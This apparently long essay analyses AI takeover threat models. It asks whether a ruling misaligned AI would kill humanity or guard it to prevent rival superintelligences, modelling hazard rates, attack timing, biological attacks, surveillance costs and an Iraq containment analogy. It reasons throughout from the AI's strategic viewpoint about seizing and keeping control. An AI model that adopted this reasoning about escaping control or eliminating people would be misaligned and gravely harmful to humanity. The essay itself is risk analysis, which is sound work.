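Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. In January 2026 she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that such an AI might be possible within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, sees less than a 10 percent chance of it within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

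The number of humanoid robots is growing quickly from a low base. The research firm Counterpoint counts more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Much of the recent growth came from shops, theme parks and other public places. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) cites an estimate by another firm, IDC, that about 70 percent of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to places like laboratories, schools and exhibitions, while about 30 percent went into real work, up from 16 percent in 2025.

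The humanoid robots now in use mostly do one task in one controlled area. At a warehouse in Georgia, Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic bins, which Sellers calls a small volume for a large distribution center. Figure AI's robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant over 11 months before the company retired them. The warehouse operator GXO plans to add up to 1,000 of Apptronik's robots over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). Tesla has started building its Optimus robot on a production line, but Elon Musk says it will need at least a year to reach 20,000 a week, or about a million a year.

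Cotra and Lee disagree about what limits robots. Cotra suspects that their software is a bigger problem than their bodies, so better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just the right force, and a human body can work for decades. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out would be a poor replacement for a human worker.

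There is less evidence about the fabs. Lee expects that chipmakers have already automated most of the routine work, leaving people to repair the machines and handle their quirks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. Cotra answers that AI companies badly want more chips, so somebody will profit by training AIs to do these jobs. A sufficiently capable AI could also read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and learn by trial and error. Neither of them knows how automated TSMC's fabs are, and Cotra would like somebody to map which work people do and which work machines do across the whole supply chain.

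Making enough robots might not be the obstacle for long. If companies ship about 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and the number doubles every year, annual shipments would reach 800,000 in 2030, slightly more than the 750,000 that IDC forecasts. Cumulative shipments would reach about 25 million by the end of 2034, close to the number of workers in Cotra's guess. But the robots would have to be as capable and durable as those workers, and robots sold in the 2020s would probably have worn out by then.

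A ruling AI could move faster than companies do, because it could convert car factories to making robots without waiting for customers. It also wouldn't have to copy the present chip industry, which people designed to produce chips cheaply in bulk. One commenter on LessWrong suggests that robots could draw circuits with electron beams, which is far slower than printing them with EUV light but probably needs much simpler machines. Cotra also thinks a superintelligence might skip humanoid robots by inventing tiny self-replicating machines. Lee agrees that a smart enough AI would probably find a way to do without human workers, but says it could take decades.

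### When the lead is small

People may still be able to threaten an AI that has just stopped needing human workers. They might have armies, laboratories and many computers, and the AI might be only somewhat more capable than they are.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, thinks that weaker AIs are more likely to kill a large share of humanity, because they would find it harder to secure victory otherwise. A commenter under the post calls this by far the most plausible path to total or near-total extinction. The commenter argues that an AI only a little smarter than humanity collectively would have to worry that people might launch missiles, sabotage it or build a competing AI. Once it had enough robots, a biological attack would make the rest of its plan simpler and less dependent on what people did next. The commenter can imagine the AI leaving people alive only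 if it became so powerful so fast that they hardly mattered, and says that Greenblatt and others find such a sudden rise the least plausible.

Greenblatt replied that coups are surprisingly bloodless and that their leaders often do best by avoiding bloodshed. He expects the same to apply to AI. The commenter considered this weak evidence, since people who seize a country generally need a population to rule. Greenblatt pointed out that the rulers of countries with great mineral wealth need very few of their citizens. Another participant answered that even those rulers have to sell the minerals, and that a massacre could bring sanctions. Sanctions wouldn't matter to an AI that didn't need to trade with people, though it might want human allies for a while.

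Greenblatt's point about timing is more convincing. An AI can gain control gradually, and killing huge numbers of people halfway through might only provoke a stronger response. His example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a misaligned AI kills almost everyone after gaining control. By then the killing hardly affects whether the takeover succeeds, and killing people earlier would only have made the outcome less certain.

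*Extinction Attacks* describes what such an AI would risk by attacking. A pathogen meant to kill billions might kill only hundreds of millions. More testing would make it more reliable but would also give people more chances to discover the plan. After a failed attack, survivors might shut the AI down and search every server in the world for its weights. If the AI waited, it could still attack later from a stronger position.

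Waiting makes sense for the AI only if its chances improve faster than people's. This may not hold when the compute floor is falling quickly or another developer is about to finish a stronger system. The prospect of a rival would then be a serious reason to strike early. Control of the chips could help people most in this situation, because delaying a rival would make waiting less risky for the AI.

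But chip control wouldn't protect the AI from missiles or sabotage, so an AI with a small lead might want to kill people even if nobody could ever build a second superintelligence. Christiano's concession that a weak AI might find it hard to make people harmless without killing them also applies to these dangers. He adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a weak AI might make deadly threats to force people to back down, and then carry them out.

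An early attack wouldn't have to kill everyone. *Extinction Attacks* points out that the AI could win even if people were still slightly stronger afterwards, provided it grew faster than they recovered. Suppose it has a quarter of humanity's remaining power after the attack. If its power doubles every year and humanity's grows by 10 percent, it overtakes humanity in a little over two years. An AI with a safe lead would have less reason to pursue the survivors, though it might do so anyway.

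Setting aside cases in which the AI's industrial growth kills everyone, Greenblatt estimates that the takeover itself has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction and would kill about a quarter of people on average. He puts the chance of extinction from industrial growth at 15 percent. These are rough guesses, and the commenter's argument would justify a much higher figure for an AI that attacked as soon as it could do without workers.

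That situation might not arise. In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three levels of automation. AI is adequate at a kind of work when it can make some progress without people. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would slow the work more than removing the people would, and supremacy when the work would go faster without people. She expects AI to reach supremacy in AI research before it is adequate at the physical work of producing chips and power. If so, by the time robots could replace workers, the AI might already be so far ahead intellectually that people would pose little danger to it.

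Being smarter than its opponents wouldn't by itself protect an AI from a missile. An AI that seized power early, while it was still fairly weak, might also automate its industry before it had outgrown its opponents. The dangerous period would then last until its lead was secure.

### Whether a late rival could do harm

When the AI is far ahead, people's ability to build a second superintelligence no longer matters much, unless that rival could do something significant with very little hardware. Earlier comparisons of the two sides' total computing power don't settle whether it could, because a small rival might avoid a direct fight.

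A rival AI probably couldn't win by growing. Suppose the ruling AI has only the equivalent of 50 million H100s, roughly the world's stock at the end of 2026, and survivors start a rival on ten. The rival would have to double its computing power about 22 times to catch up. After ten doublings it would have about 10,000 chips, probably too many to hide from an AI that ran the grid, but still only about one five-thousandth of the ruling AI's computing power. It also couldn't buy chips if the ruling AI made them all.

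The rival could try to steal computing power instead. *Import AI 467*, an issue of Clark's newsletter on AI research, describes a prototype computer virus that uses AI models to break into machines, then runs those models on the machines' GPUs to find its next targets. A rival that could do this to the ruling AI's data centers would no longer be limited to ten chips. But the prototype attacks ordinary computers, and a superintelligence would presumably defend its machines far better.

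To break in, the rival would need to find a flaw that the ruling AI had missed. If the ruling AI had used even a thousandth of its 50 million chips to look for flaws for a year, the rival's ten chips would need 5,000 years to do as much searching. This assumes that both search in the same way, but a rival with a different design might immediately see a flaw that the ruling AI would overlook. Every new piece of software could also contain new flaws. Any given attempt by a small rival would be unlikely to succeed, though a single success would be enough for it to break in.

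Surprise would help a rival on Earth. If the ruling AI had met no resistance for centuries, it might have moved its defenses elsewhere. If it had spread over many star systems, it couldn't use most of its computing against the rival, because messages and reinforcements would take years or millennia to arrive. But distance would help the rival only if the ruling AI had left Earth poorly guarded.

A rival could also aim to do damage without taking control. If its attack had to match the ruling AI's resources, it would achieve almost nothing, because ten H100s draw about 14 kilowatts, or 4 parts in 10^23 of the Sun's output. But the damage from an attack that spread by itself wouldn't depend on the attacker's size. A self-replicating machine or program might need very little computing once somebody had designed it. The ruling AI would have had much longer to invent such weapons and find ways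 to stop them, but there might be no defense against some of them.

People who stole model weights would avoid most of the work of building a capable rival. A copy of the ruling AI's model would know many of its methods and might pass for one of its legitimate copies. But the copy would probably also share the ruling AI's goals and might betray the people who stole it. They would first have to retrain it without being deceived by it, a problem that developers failed to solve before the takeover. An old model from another developer might be easier to work with but would be much less capable.

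A late rival with a few chips seems very unlikely to overthrow an AI that has a vast lead and keeps strong defenses nearby. Its best chance would be an attack that needed little computing power, exploited a flaw the ruling AI couldn't see, and worked before anyone noticed the rival existed. The ruling AI could greatly reduce that chance without killing anyone by isolating its systems from one another, so that a single flaw couldn't bring them all down.

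### Rivals that people didn't build

The ruling AI may need such defenses even if no humans survive. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that a superintelligence is much better than people at building the next superintelligence, and that its concern should be whether its own successors will share its goals. People working without a superintelligence's help wouldn't be competitive, so the fear that they might build a rival could matter only during the transition, before the AI was fully dominant.

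Another commenter replied that an AI can have more than one problem at a time. The first commenter answered that human-built AIs would stay relevant only if intelligence had a limit somewhat above the human level. People might then eventually build an AI about as intelligent as the ruling one, which could no longer increase its lead. Without such a limit, the lead would grow with each generation of the ruling AI's successors.

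This is a good reason to expect the danger from people to shrink, but the danger could persist even if intelligence had no limit, because a much less intelligent rival could still do harm with a self-spreading weapon. Some precautions against a bad successor also wouldn't work against a human project. The ruling AI could test a successor on its own machines before giving it any power, but it couldn't test a rival that humans built somewhere it didn't know about. Defenses that limited the damage from one disloyal copy would help in both cases. If the AI had already built such defenses, killing people would add less to its security than Soares's argument suggests.

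If several AIs had taken over together, each would face a more immediate threat from the others' data centers than from a hidden cluster of ten chips. But one AI could give people chips or a copy of its weights to make trouble for another, and people could then run a rival AI with little ingenuity of their own. An AI that feared this might want to eliminate people, though it could also make a treaty with the other AIs to keep people isolated.

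Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Growing a few days faster would hardly matter to AIs as a group, but it could win one of them a much larger share of everything. Each might therefore take people's resources or wreck their habitat to get ahead. Greenblatt also thinks mass deaths are more likely if there are many rogue AIs, because only one of them has to benefit from killing. Another commenter on his post adds that an AI expecting a competitor to strike may accept a risky plan it would otherwise reject.

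Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources. He told Christiano that they probably disagree about how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If Soares is right, the ruling AI would soon face no equal, and human-built rivals would give it a reason to kill humans only if those rivals were dangerous on their own.

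## Whether killing costs less than guarding people for ever

Even if people could build a dangerous rival unless stopped, the ruling AI would have a reason to kill them only if killing them were easier than guarding them. Soares thinks it would be, while Christiano thinks guarding would take so few resources that other considerations would decide. Neither worked through the whole comparison. A simple model helps show what they would have to disagree about, though its examples use made-up numbers because nobody knows the real ones.

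### What denial would cost

The model has four quantities. The first, c, is what the AI gives up each year by leaving people alive, including the resources it uses to guard them. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that denial fails, and L is what the AI loses if that happens. The discount rate, r, measures how much less the AI minds a loss for each year the loss is delayed. Even an AI that cared equally about every year would have some reason to discount later losses, because an accident or a war with another AI might end its rule before people did.

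If h and r stay the same, the chance that denial still holds after t years is e^(−ht). In each year that it holds, the AI pays c and also expects to lose hL on average. Discounting these amounts and adding them up over the whole future gives

cost of denial = (c + hL) / (r + h)

An AI that cares only about saving resources will kill people if killing them takes fewer resources than guarding them for ever.

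Suppose that guarding people takes a billionth of the AI's resources each year, and that the AI would lose everything if the guarding failed. The table shows what share of those resources the AI would lose through denial.

| Hazard rate per year | Cost if the AI discounts by 1% a year | Cost if it discounts by 0.001% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 99% |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 9.1% |
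| One in a billion | 0.00002% | 0.02% |

At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent, the AI loses a million times as much from the risk of failure as from guarding people. Guarding matters only when the hazard rate is one in a billion, where it accounts for half the total loss.

The AI's patience matters about as much as the hazard rate. An AI that wanted to expand through space might be very patient, because a year's delay would put very few galaxies out of its reach.

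### If the risk never falls

For a perfectly patient AI, r is zero and the cost of denial becomes L + c/h. The AI keeps guards for an average of 1/h years and then loses L anyway. With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, denial has a 63 percent chance of failing within 1,000 years and more than a 99.99 percent chance within 10,000. Better guards that cut the hazard to 0.01 percent would only make failure take ten times as long on average. The AI would therefore do better to kill people whenever K was less than L, even if c were zero.

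That result depends partly on assuming that the AI loses the same amount no matter when denial fails. An AI that had ruled for billions of years would already have gained much of what it wanted. Suppose it can use the universe for ten billion years, gains equally from each year, and loses only the years that remain when denial fails. With a hazard rate of one in ten billion per year, denial has a 63 percent chance of failing in that time, but the AI loses only 37 percent of the total on average. An AI that puts no value on people would still have little reason to accept that loss for their sake.

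### If the risk shrinks

The outlook is very different if the guards keep getting better. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.1 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The risk over the whole future is then roughly

0.1% × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.1% / 0.1 = 1%

A perfectly patient AI would therefore have about a 99 percent chance of never losing control, however long people lived. The total depends on both the starting risk and the speed of the improvement:

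| Hazard rate in the first year | Yearly fall in the hazard rate | Chance that denial ever fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 10% | 40% |

If the total is 1 percent, about half of it falls in the first seven years, and only about 0.005 percent remains after 50 years. The AI would gain most from killing people early. If it let them live through the first few decades, it would have much less reason to kill them afterwards.

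In theory, denial could be certain to fail eventually even if the hazard fell for ever. For example, the hazard might be 0.1 percent in the first year, half that figure in the second, a third of the first year's figure in the third, and so on. The sum of these hazards eventually exceeds any fixed number, but it grows so slowly that the chance of a failure within 10^36 years would be only about 8 percent.

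Whether the hazard falls at all depends on whether the AI's defenses improve faster than the compute floor drops. One way to picture this is to multiply the number of groups that have enough chips by the chance that any one of them finishes a rival unnoticed in a given year. Suppose that each time the floor halves, twice as many groups have enough chips. The defenses then have to improve at these rates:

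| The compute floor halves every | Yearly growth in capable groups | Yearly cut in each group's chances that keeps the hazard level | Yearly cut that lowers the hazard by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8× | 65% | 68% |
| 24 months | 1.4× | 29% | 36% |
| 10 years | 1.07× | 7% | 16% |

With an 8-month halving time, an AI would have to make its guards about three times as good every year, which seems hard to keep up for long. With a halving time of ten years, ordinary improvements might be enough. The real number of groups wouldn't grow so smoothly, though, and could jump from thousands to millions almost at once if the floor dropped to the level of a gaming computer.

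The AI would then need guards that it had already built. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar point in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper about inventions that might let a few people devastate civilization. He thinks a highly reliable surveillance system would take many years to set up, but there might be only hours or days of warning before such an invention spread. He suggests that a government could build the system in advance without fully using it. A ruling AI could likewise locate everybody and place guards nearby, but watch closely only when the floor got low.

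The number of capable groups can't grow for ever. If one group has enough chips today, 33 doublings would make every person on Earth a separate threat. That would take 22 years with an 8-month halving time and 66 years with a 24-month one. After that, or once the floor stops falling because nobody can find a better method, any further improvement in the guards lowers the hazard.

But the guards might stop improving too. Bostrom considers dangers for which attackers would keep their advantage even at technological maturity, when nothing important is left to invent. If hiding a rival were still easier than finding one at that point, some constant hazard would remain. Suppose the hazard falls by a tenth a year until it reaches one in a million, after about 66 years, and then stays there. The AI's risk would be about 1 percent over those 66 years, but 63 percent over the million years that follow.

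The AI might greatly reduce the remaining hazard by using several separate safeguards. If each of three safeguards misses one project in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one project in a billion. But if they share a flaw, a group that finds it can get past all of them. The reduction therefore depends largely on whether an AI could build safeguards that don't share its own blind spots.

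### What elimination would cost

Killing everyone might take very little energy or equipment. Most of K would come from the risk that the attempt went wrong and from whatever the AI lost by no longer having people.

After a failed attack, even people who had put up with denial would have strong reason to retaliate or to take wild risks to build a rival. Suppose the failure raised the hazard rate from 0.1 to 5 percent, after which it fell by a tenth a year as before. The chance that people eventually defeated the AI would rise from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. On these numbers, attacking would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure was below about 2.5 percent.

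One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought that the first AI to try to wipe out humanity might well be unable to do it. A ruling AI would have better odds than most, especially if it already had an armed guard beside every person, but those guards would also make it safer to leave people alive. Both options would be dangerous for an AI without the guards and might be quite safe once it had them. It is therefore misleading to compare a mature AI's reliable killing with a new AI's incomplete confiscation.

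Hidden survivors are another problem, because killing most people might not remove most of the risk. In a related argument, Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction might cut the danger from a new weapon by only 5 or 10 percent, since nobody knows, even to within several factors of ten, how many such people it would take to destroy civilization. His figures fit an uncertainty of between three and six factors of ten. If the AI was equally unsure how many people would have to be alive for one group to build a rival, killing 99 percent of humanity would remove only a third to two-thirds of the risk and leave about 80 million people alive.

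Those survivors would have lost their factories and much of their food supply, so they might be far less dangerous than one would expect from their number. But they would include many of the people who were best at hiding. The AI could never be quite sure that it had found the last of them, and would have to go on searching caves, bunkers and islands for years. It would therefore still have to do some of the work of guarding people after trying to kill them all.

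The AI would also lose anything living people could do for it. Their labor would matter only until machines could replace it, but their information might be useful for longer. In the same discussion, a commenter complained that Soares had left out people's possible value to an AI for trade and science. People would be the only naturally evolved civilization the AI knew, and studying them might help it predict others it could meet in space. They would also remember things nobody had written down.

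The AI could, however, keep much of this information by preserving people's brains instead of keeping them awake. Greenblatt's estimate of how many people an AI would kill doesn't count cases in which it preserves everyone's brains and revives them later. Preserved people can't build a rival, and storing them would probably take much less work than guarding them. The AI could also revive them if it later found a use for them, which it couldn't do if it had simply killed them. For those people, preservation would be hard to distinguish from extinction unless the AI eventually woke them. The value of human knowledge is therefore a stronger reason for the AI to preserve people's brains than to let them go on living as they do now.

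The AI can put off killing people but can't undo it, so each year it chooses whether to wait another year, which means a loss of c + hL. In the example where the total risk is 1 percent, the loss from waiting in the first year is about 0.1 percent of everything the AI has. This falls to 0.035 percent after ten years and 0.0005 percent after fifty. Suppose the chance of botching an attack is 2 percent now but would be 1 percent next year. A botched attack loses the AI about 40 percent of everything on average, so waiting reduces the expected loss from an attack by 0.4 percent of everything it has, four times the first-year loss from waiting.

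An AI that reasoned this way might postpone the attack each year until little risk was left to remove, unless the compute floor fell faster than the guards improved.

### Containing Iraq or invading it

Governments have faced similar choices between containing a threat indefinitely and fighting to remove it. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that under very broad conditions, rational states can find a settlement that both prefer to a risky and destructive war. If both sides can predict roughly how a war would end, they can agree to that outcome without fighting.

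Andrew Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, points out that this reasoning usually assumes that peace is free. Rivals at peace often have to pay for armies, sanctions and inspections. If these cost the two sides more than a war would, there is no way to divide what is left under peace that gives both sides as much as they would expect from fighting. Coe calls this costly peace and uses it to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

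After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States tried to contain Iraq with economic sanctions, no-fly zones, weapons inspections and troops stationed nearby. In Coe's model, the United States chooses in each period whether to contain Iraq and whether to go to war, while Iraq chooses whether to pursue nuclear weapons. Containment makes Iraq less likely to get nuclear weapons but is costly for both countries. Coe shows that, under assumptions he thinks were realistic, war breaks out if and only if containment costs the two countries more than war would.

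The model produces this result because Iraq can't make a believable promise not to seek nuclear weapons, or not to exploit them once it has them, and the United States can't monitor it perfectly without expense. People ruled by an AI would have the same difficulty. They could promise never to build a rival, but the AI would have no reason to trust eight billion people and all their descendants to keep that promise.

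Coe argues that containing Iraq became harder to sustain during the 1990s. The sanctions impoverished ordinary Iraqis and lost support abroad, while France, Russia and China profited from trade with Iraq. The Americans had meant containment to be temporary, expecting Iraqi generals to overthrow Saddam Hussein, but by 1999 they had largely given up that hope. Meanwhile Iraq's army decayed and the American army improved, so a war looked easier. A falling compute floor could have a similar effect on a ruling AI, because guarding people would take more effort while the AI's growing power made killing them easier. But that power would also make guarding them easier, whereas better bombers did nothing to stop Iraq's neighbors from smuggling.

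In March 2003 the economists Steven Davis, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated that containing Iraq would cost the United States about $19 billion a year. They put the total at $380 billion, or 20 times the yearly cost, after discounting and allowing for the chance that Saddam's regime would end on its own. The formula for the cost of denial gives the same total if it omits the risk of an Iraqi attack and uses a discount rate and a yearly chance of the regime ending that add up to 5 percent.

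In a later version they considered a wider range of cases. By Coe's account, they estimated that containment would cost between $300 billion and $700 billion and war between $100 billion and $870 billion. Nordhaus (2002), in *The Economic Consequences of a War in Iraq*, estimated that a war would cost the United States between $100 billion and $1.9 trillion over ten years. These ranges overlap too much to show which option was cheaper. Coe concludes that the choice depended mostly on what the people in power believed.

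Davis, Murphy and Topel's beliefs about the hazard could easily have decided the result. They assumed that leaving Saddam in power would raise the chance of a major terrorist attack by four percentage points in any given year. A blogger in Marginal Revolution's *Economic costs and benefits of the Iraq War* (2006) very much doubted this. If such an attack did $100 billion of damage, four points would add $4 billion a year to the cost of containment, or $80 billion in total at the same 5 percent. Half a point would add only $10 billion. If an attack did $1 trillion of damage, the difference between four points and half a point would be $700 billion, about as much as the highest estimate for containment itself.

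Iraq was much less dangerous than Washington believed. American intelligence agencies estimated in 2002 that it was five to seven years away from a nuclear weapon. But Coe reports that it had temporarily abandoned its weapons of mass destruction, partly in the hope of getting the sanctions lifted, and that its ability to restart the nuclear program had been decaying for years. The Americans became nearly certain of this only after they invaded. Nordhaus reviewed several past wars and found that nations have consistently underestimated what wars would cost. An AI that made both mistakes would kill people who posed little threat to it, at greater risk to itself than it expected. An AI would probably forecast better than a government, but it would have no earlier cases of an AI ruling humans to learn from.

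In other ways Iraq is a poor model for a world that an AI already controls. The Americans invaded to replace a government, not to kill everyone who might one day build a bomb. The invasion is more like the AI's original takeover, and the occupation is more like denial. Much of the war's cost, in the highest estimate, came from policing and rebuilding the country afterwards, an expense an AI would avoid if it left nobody alive.

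Coe also adds up the costs to both sides. If a ruling AI did that, it would hardly ever kill people, because they would lose everything by dying. An indifferent AI would count only its own costs. People could try to bargain by offering something it couldn't easily take by force, such as honest cooperation with the guards. They might hand in hidden chips, report neighbors they suspect and accept cameras in their homes, which would lower both c and h. But eight billion people, unlike two governments, couldn't make such a deal and be sure that everyone would keep it, and a few hundred who refused might be enough to ruin it.

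### The cost of watching everyone

Bostrom's paper includes a rough figure for c. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. AI software interprets the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP.

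Guarding eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. A ruling AI whose economy was no bigger than today's would notice the expense but could probably afford it. If the economy grew a millionfold and the cost stayed the same, its share of the economy would fall below one part in 100 million. Bostrom's system also needs far less than a superintelligent drone for each person, and he expected cheaper cameras and better software to make it feasible soon.

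However, the $140 is an assumption about how far the price might fall, and it does not measure the hazard rate. Suppose the tags catch 99.9 percent of the groups that try to build a rival. If a thousand groups try every year, one gets through each year on average. A police force might tolerate that rate for ordinary murders, but an AI that could lose everything to a single success could not. To bring the hazard down to 0.1 percent a year, the system could miss only one group in a million.

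Bostrom's government would also have much more public support than a misaligned AI would. He imagines it protecting the public from a small number of people who want to destroy cities, after several disasters have made the danger obvious, so most citizens would want the tags to work. People living under a misaligned AI might instead help each other tamper with them, and the AI would have to replace the human officers with its own copies.

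The tags would be most useful against projects that require visible activity, such as wiring up a room full of GPUs. Software is harder to judge, but Bostrom notes that cameras could record everything people typed and had on their screens, so encryption wouldn't protect them. To hide a project, people would have to work in their heads or get away from every tag and camera. Universal surveillance is therefore a serious answer to a low compute floor.

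### When neither option costs much

If killing people and guarding them for ever would both use almost none of the AI's resources, a slight preference could decide between them, as Christiano argues. An AI that could save a billionth of its resources by killing everyone would spare them if it valued their survival at two billionths.

Christiano thinks such small preferences are common. He points out that human societies spend much more than a trillionth of their resources on things such as treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that most of them are fairly sure don't exist. Another commenter suggests that an AI trained on human culture might acquire some respect for the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI wouldn't want to create humans if there were none, but it would be reluctant to harm those who already exist. A slight dislike of people would just as easily make an AI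 prefer to kill them.

The ruling AI might also have a reason to keep humans alive if it could one day meet aliens, since some of them might reward it for having done so. Christiano also suggests that a civilization could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had won, and reward those that treated people kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a test might spare people. He adds that an AI's choice could be evidence of how similar minds elsewhere would choose, which might give it a reason to be considerate to any evolved civilization. Soares says this last idea has seemed like mumbo-jumbo to him whenever he has looked at it closely. Another commenter thinks that anyone who relies on helpful aliens has given up on solving the problem.

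These considerations can be decisive only if the risk of losing control is also tiny. In the example with a shrinking hazard, the guards might take a billionth of the AI's resources a year, but people would still have a 1 percent chance of eventually taking everything. If killing them was perfectly safe, an AI would spare them only if it valued their survival at about 1 percent of all it had. That would be a substantial preference, perhaps comparable to the share rich countries spend on foreign aid. A suspicion that it was being tested would have to be just as strong. If the reward for sparing them was worth as much as everything the AI had, the AI would have to believe it had about a 1 percent chance of getting that reward.

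But if killing people carried a risk of 0.9999 percent, the difference in risk would be only one in a million, and an AI with a very weak preference for human survival would let them live. Christiano's argument therefore requires denial to be nearly as safe as killing, rather than almost perfectly safe, and killing carries its own risks from a botched attack or hidden survivors.

Even then, an outside incentive might not keep people alive in the form they would want. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to alien trading partners. If the buyers accepted recordings instead of living people, the AI could be paid without leaving anyone on Earth who might build a rival AI.

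## What reasons to kill would remain

Suppose the ruling AI can use almost none of its resources to keep chips from people so completely that no survivor will ever build a rival. The AI then has no reason to kill people for fear of a second superintelligence, but it might still kill them for another reason, or let them die while it pursued other goals.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt gives numerical estimates for the possible causes of death in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people then alive will die on average across the possible outcomes, with about a 25 percent chance of extinction. His broad definition of death includes an AI rewiring someone into a very different person without their informed consent.

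He considers three causes: the takeover itself, the AI's industrial expansion afterwards, and an active wish to harm people.

Greenblatt estimates that expansion would cause the most deaths. An AI that built factories and power stations as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for materials, and everyone would die unless it had some reason to prevent that. He gives perhaps an 85 percent chance that it would have at least a slight reason, either because it cared about people or because someone else would reward it for sparing them. He then allows a 20 percent chance that a slight reason wouldn't be enough, which leaves about a 70 percent chance that it saves people. Allowing for AIs that care a lot about people or don't want to expand quickly makes him a little more optimistic, and he ends up with a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity,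 including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. On average, he estimates, it kills about 30 percent of people.

An active wish to harm people adds an 8 percent chance of many deaths and a 4 percent chance of extinction. People feature heavily in an AI's training, so it might acquire some strange desire about them. Greenblatt doubts that such a desire would usually survive once the AI reflected on it. As noted earlier, the takeover itself would kill a quarter of people on average and add a 5 percent chance of extinction.

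The fear of rivals is only one part of the takeover category, which also covers deaths in the fighting and in failed attempts to seize power. If the three causes are independent, preventing every death in that category would lower the average share of people killed from about 50 percent to about 34 percent, and the chance of extinction from about 22 percent (which Greenblatt rounds up to 25) to 18 percent. Denying rivals chips would help less than that, because much of the killing might happen before the AI controlled any chip factories, and an AI with a small lead would also fear missiles and sabotage.

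Greenblatt later became somewhat more pessimistic. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he put the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something about as bad, at maybe 35 percent, and the chance of something effectively like extinction at maybe 25 percent. It is unclear from his wording whether the 25 percent covers expansion alone, which would make it an increase from 15 percent, or every cause, in which case it has hardly changed. He says that much of the revision comes from uncertainty about what counts as extinction.

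### Soares's claim that extinction is overdetermined

Soares thinks removing the fear of rivals would change very little. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he calls extinction "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would be enough. His main argument is about resources, and he adds the danger of a rival only afterwards.

The resource argument is that an indifferent AI would take the energy in living things as well as the Sun's, as long as the biosphere yielded more energy than it took to collect. Soares recalls, but has not rechecked, that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. Christiano considers that gain a rounding error. But Soares says that even if the AI left the biosphere alone, Earth would freeze once the AI had surrounded the Sun with collectors. Christiano thinks rapid industrialization would wreck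 the climate well before then, and that this is a much more plausible way for people to die.

How much denial helps therefore depends on p, the chance that these other causes kill everyone. Let q be the chance that the fear of rivals would independently do so. Removing that fear lowers the chance of extinction from p + q(1 − p) to p. If q is 50 percent, the chance of extinction falls from 97.5 to 95 percent when p is 95 percent, and from 60 to 20 percent when p is 20 percent. Soares's argument is very strong if the AI is completely indifferent to people, but much weaker if it might care about them a little.

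The causes aren't fully independent, though. Greenblatt notes that a tiny wish to keep people alive could prevent deaths from expansion but probably wouldn't prevent many deaths in a takeover. Such a wish can save people only if leaving them alive is almost as safe for the AI as killing them. Controlling the chip supply could therefore save people from an AI that cares about them slightly, though it would save nobody from one that doesn't care at all.

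### How much sparing people would slow the AI down

Greenblatt suggests that an AI that wanted to save people could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while it moved everyone into them, and then resume expanding. He thinks this would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Keeping Earth habitable would delay it longer, because more of the early growth would have to happen in space, but he still expects a delay of less than three years and probably less than one. He estimates that under either option the AI would give up less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

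Astronomical calculations support him. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates that the part of the universe a civilization on Earth could ever affect shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year. A month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion, twice the rough figure given earlier, and three years would lose about three parts in 5 billion. Ord adds that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves a civilization's chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. A patient AI might well wait a year just to check its plans.

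Once the AI had spread to other galaxies, leaving people a whole star would be a far smaller loss than the delay. Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies within reach. If each has a hundred billion stars, the Sun is one of about 2 × 10^21 stars the AI could reach.

The ways of saving people that take the fewest resources would not let them go on living as they do now. An AI that cared very slightly about people might boil the oceans and keep everyone in shelters, or scan their brains and run the copies on computers. Greenblatt guesses that running only copies might take just a trillionth of the AI's resources. He doesn't count being replaced by a copy as death if people would accept it on reflection, but many people would call it death.

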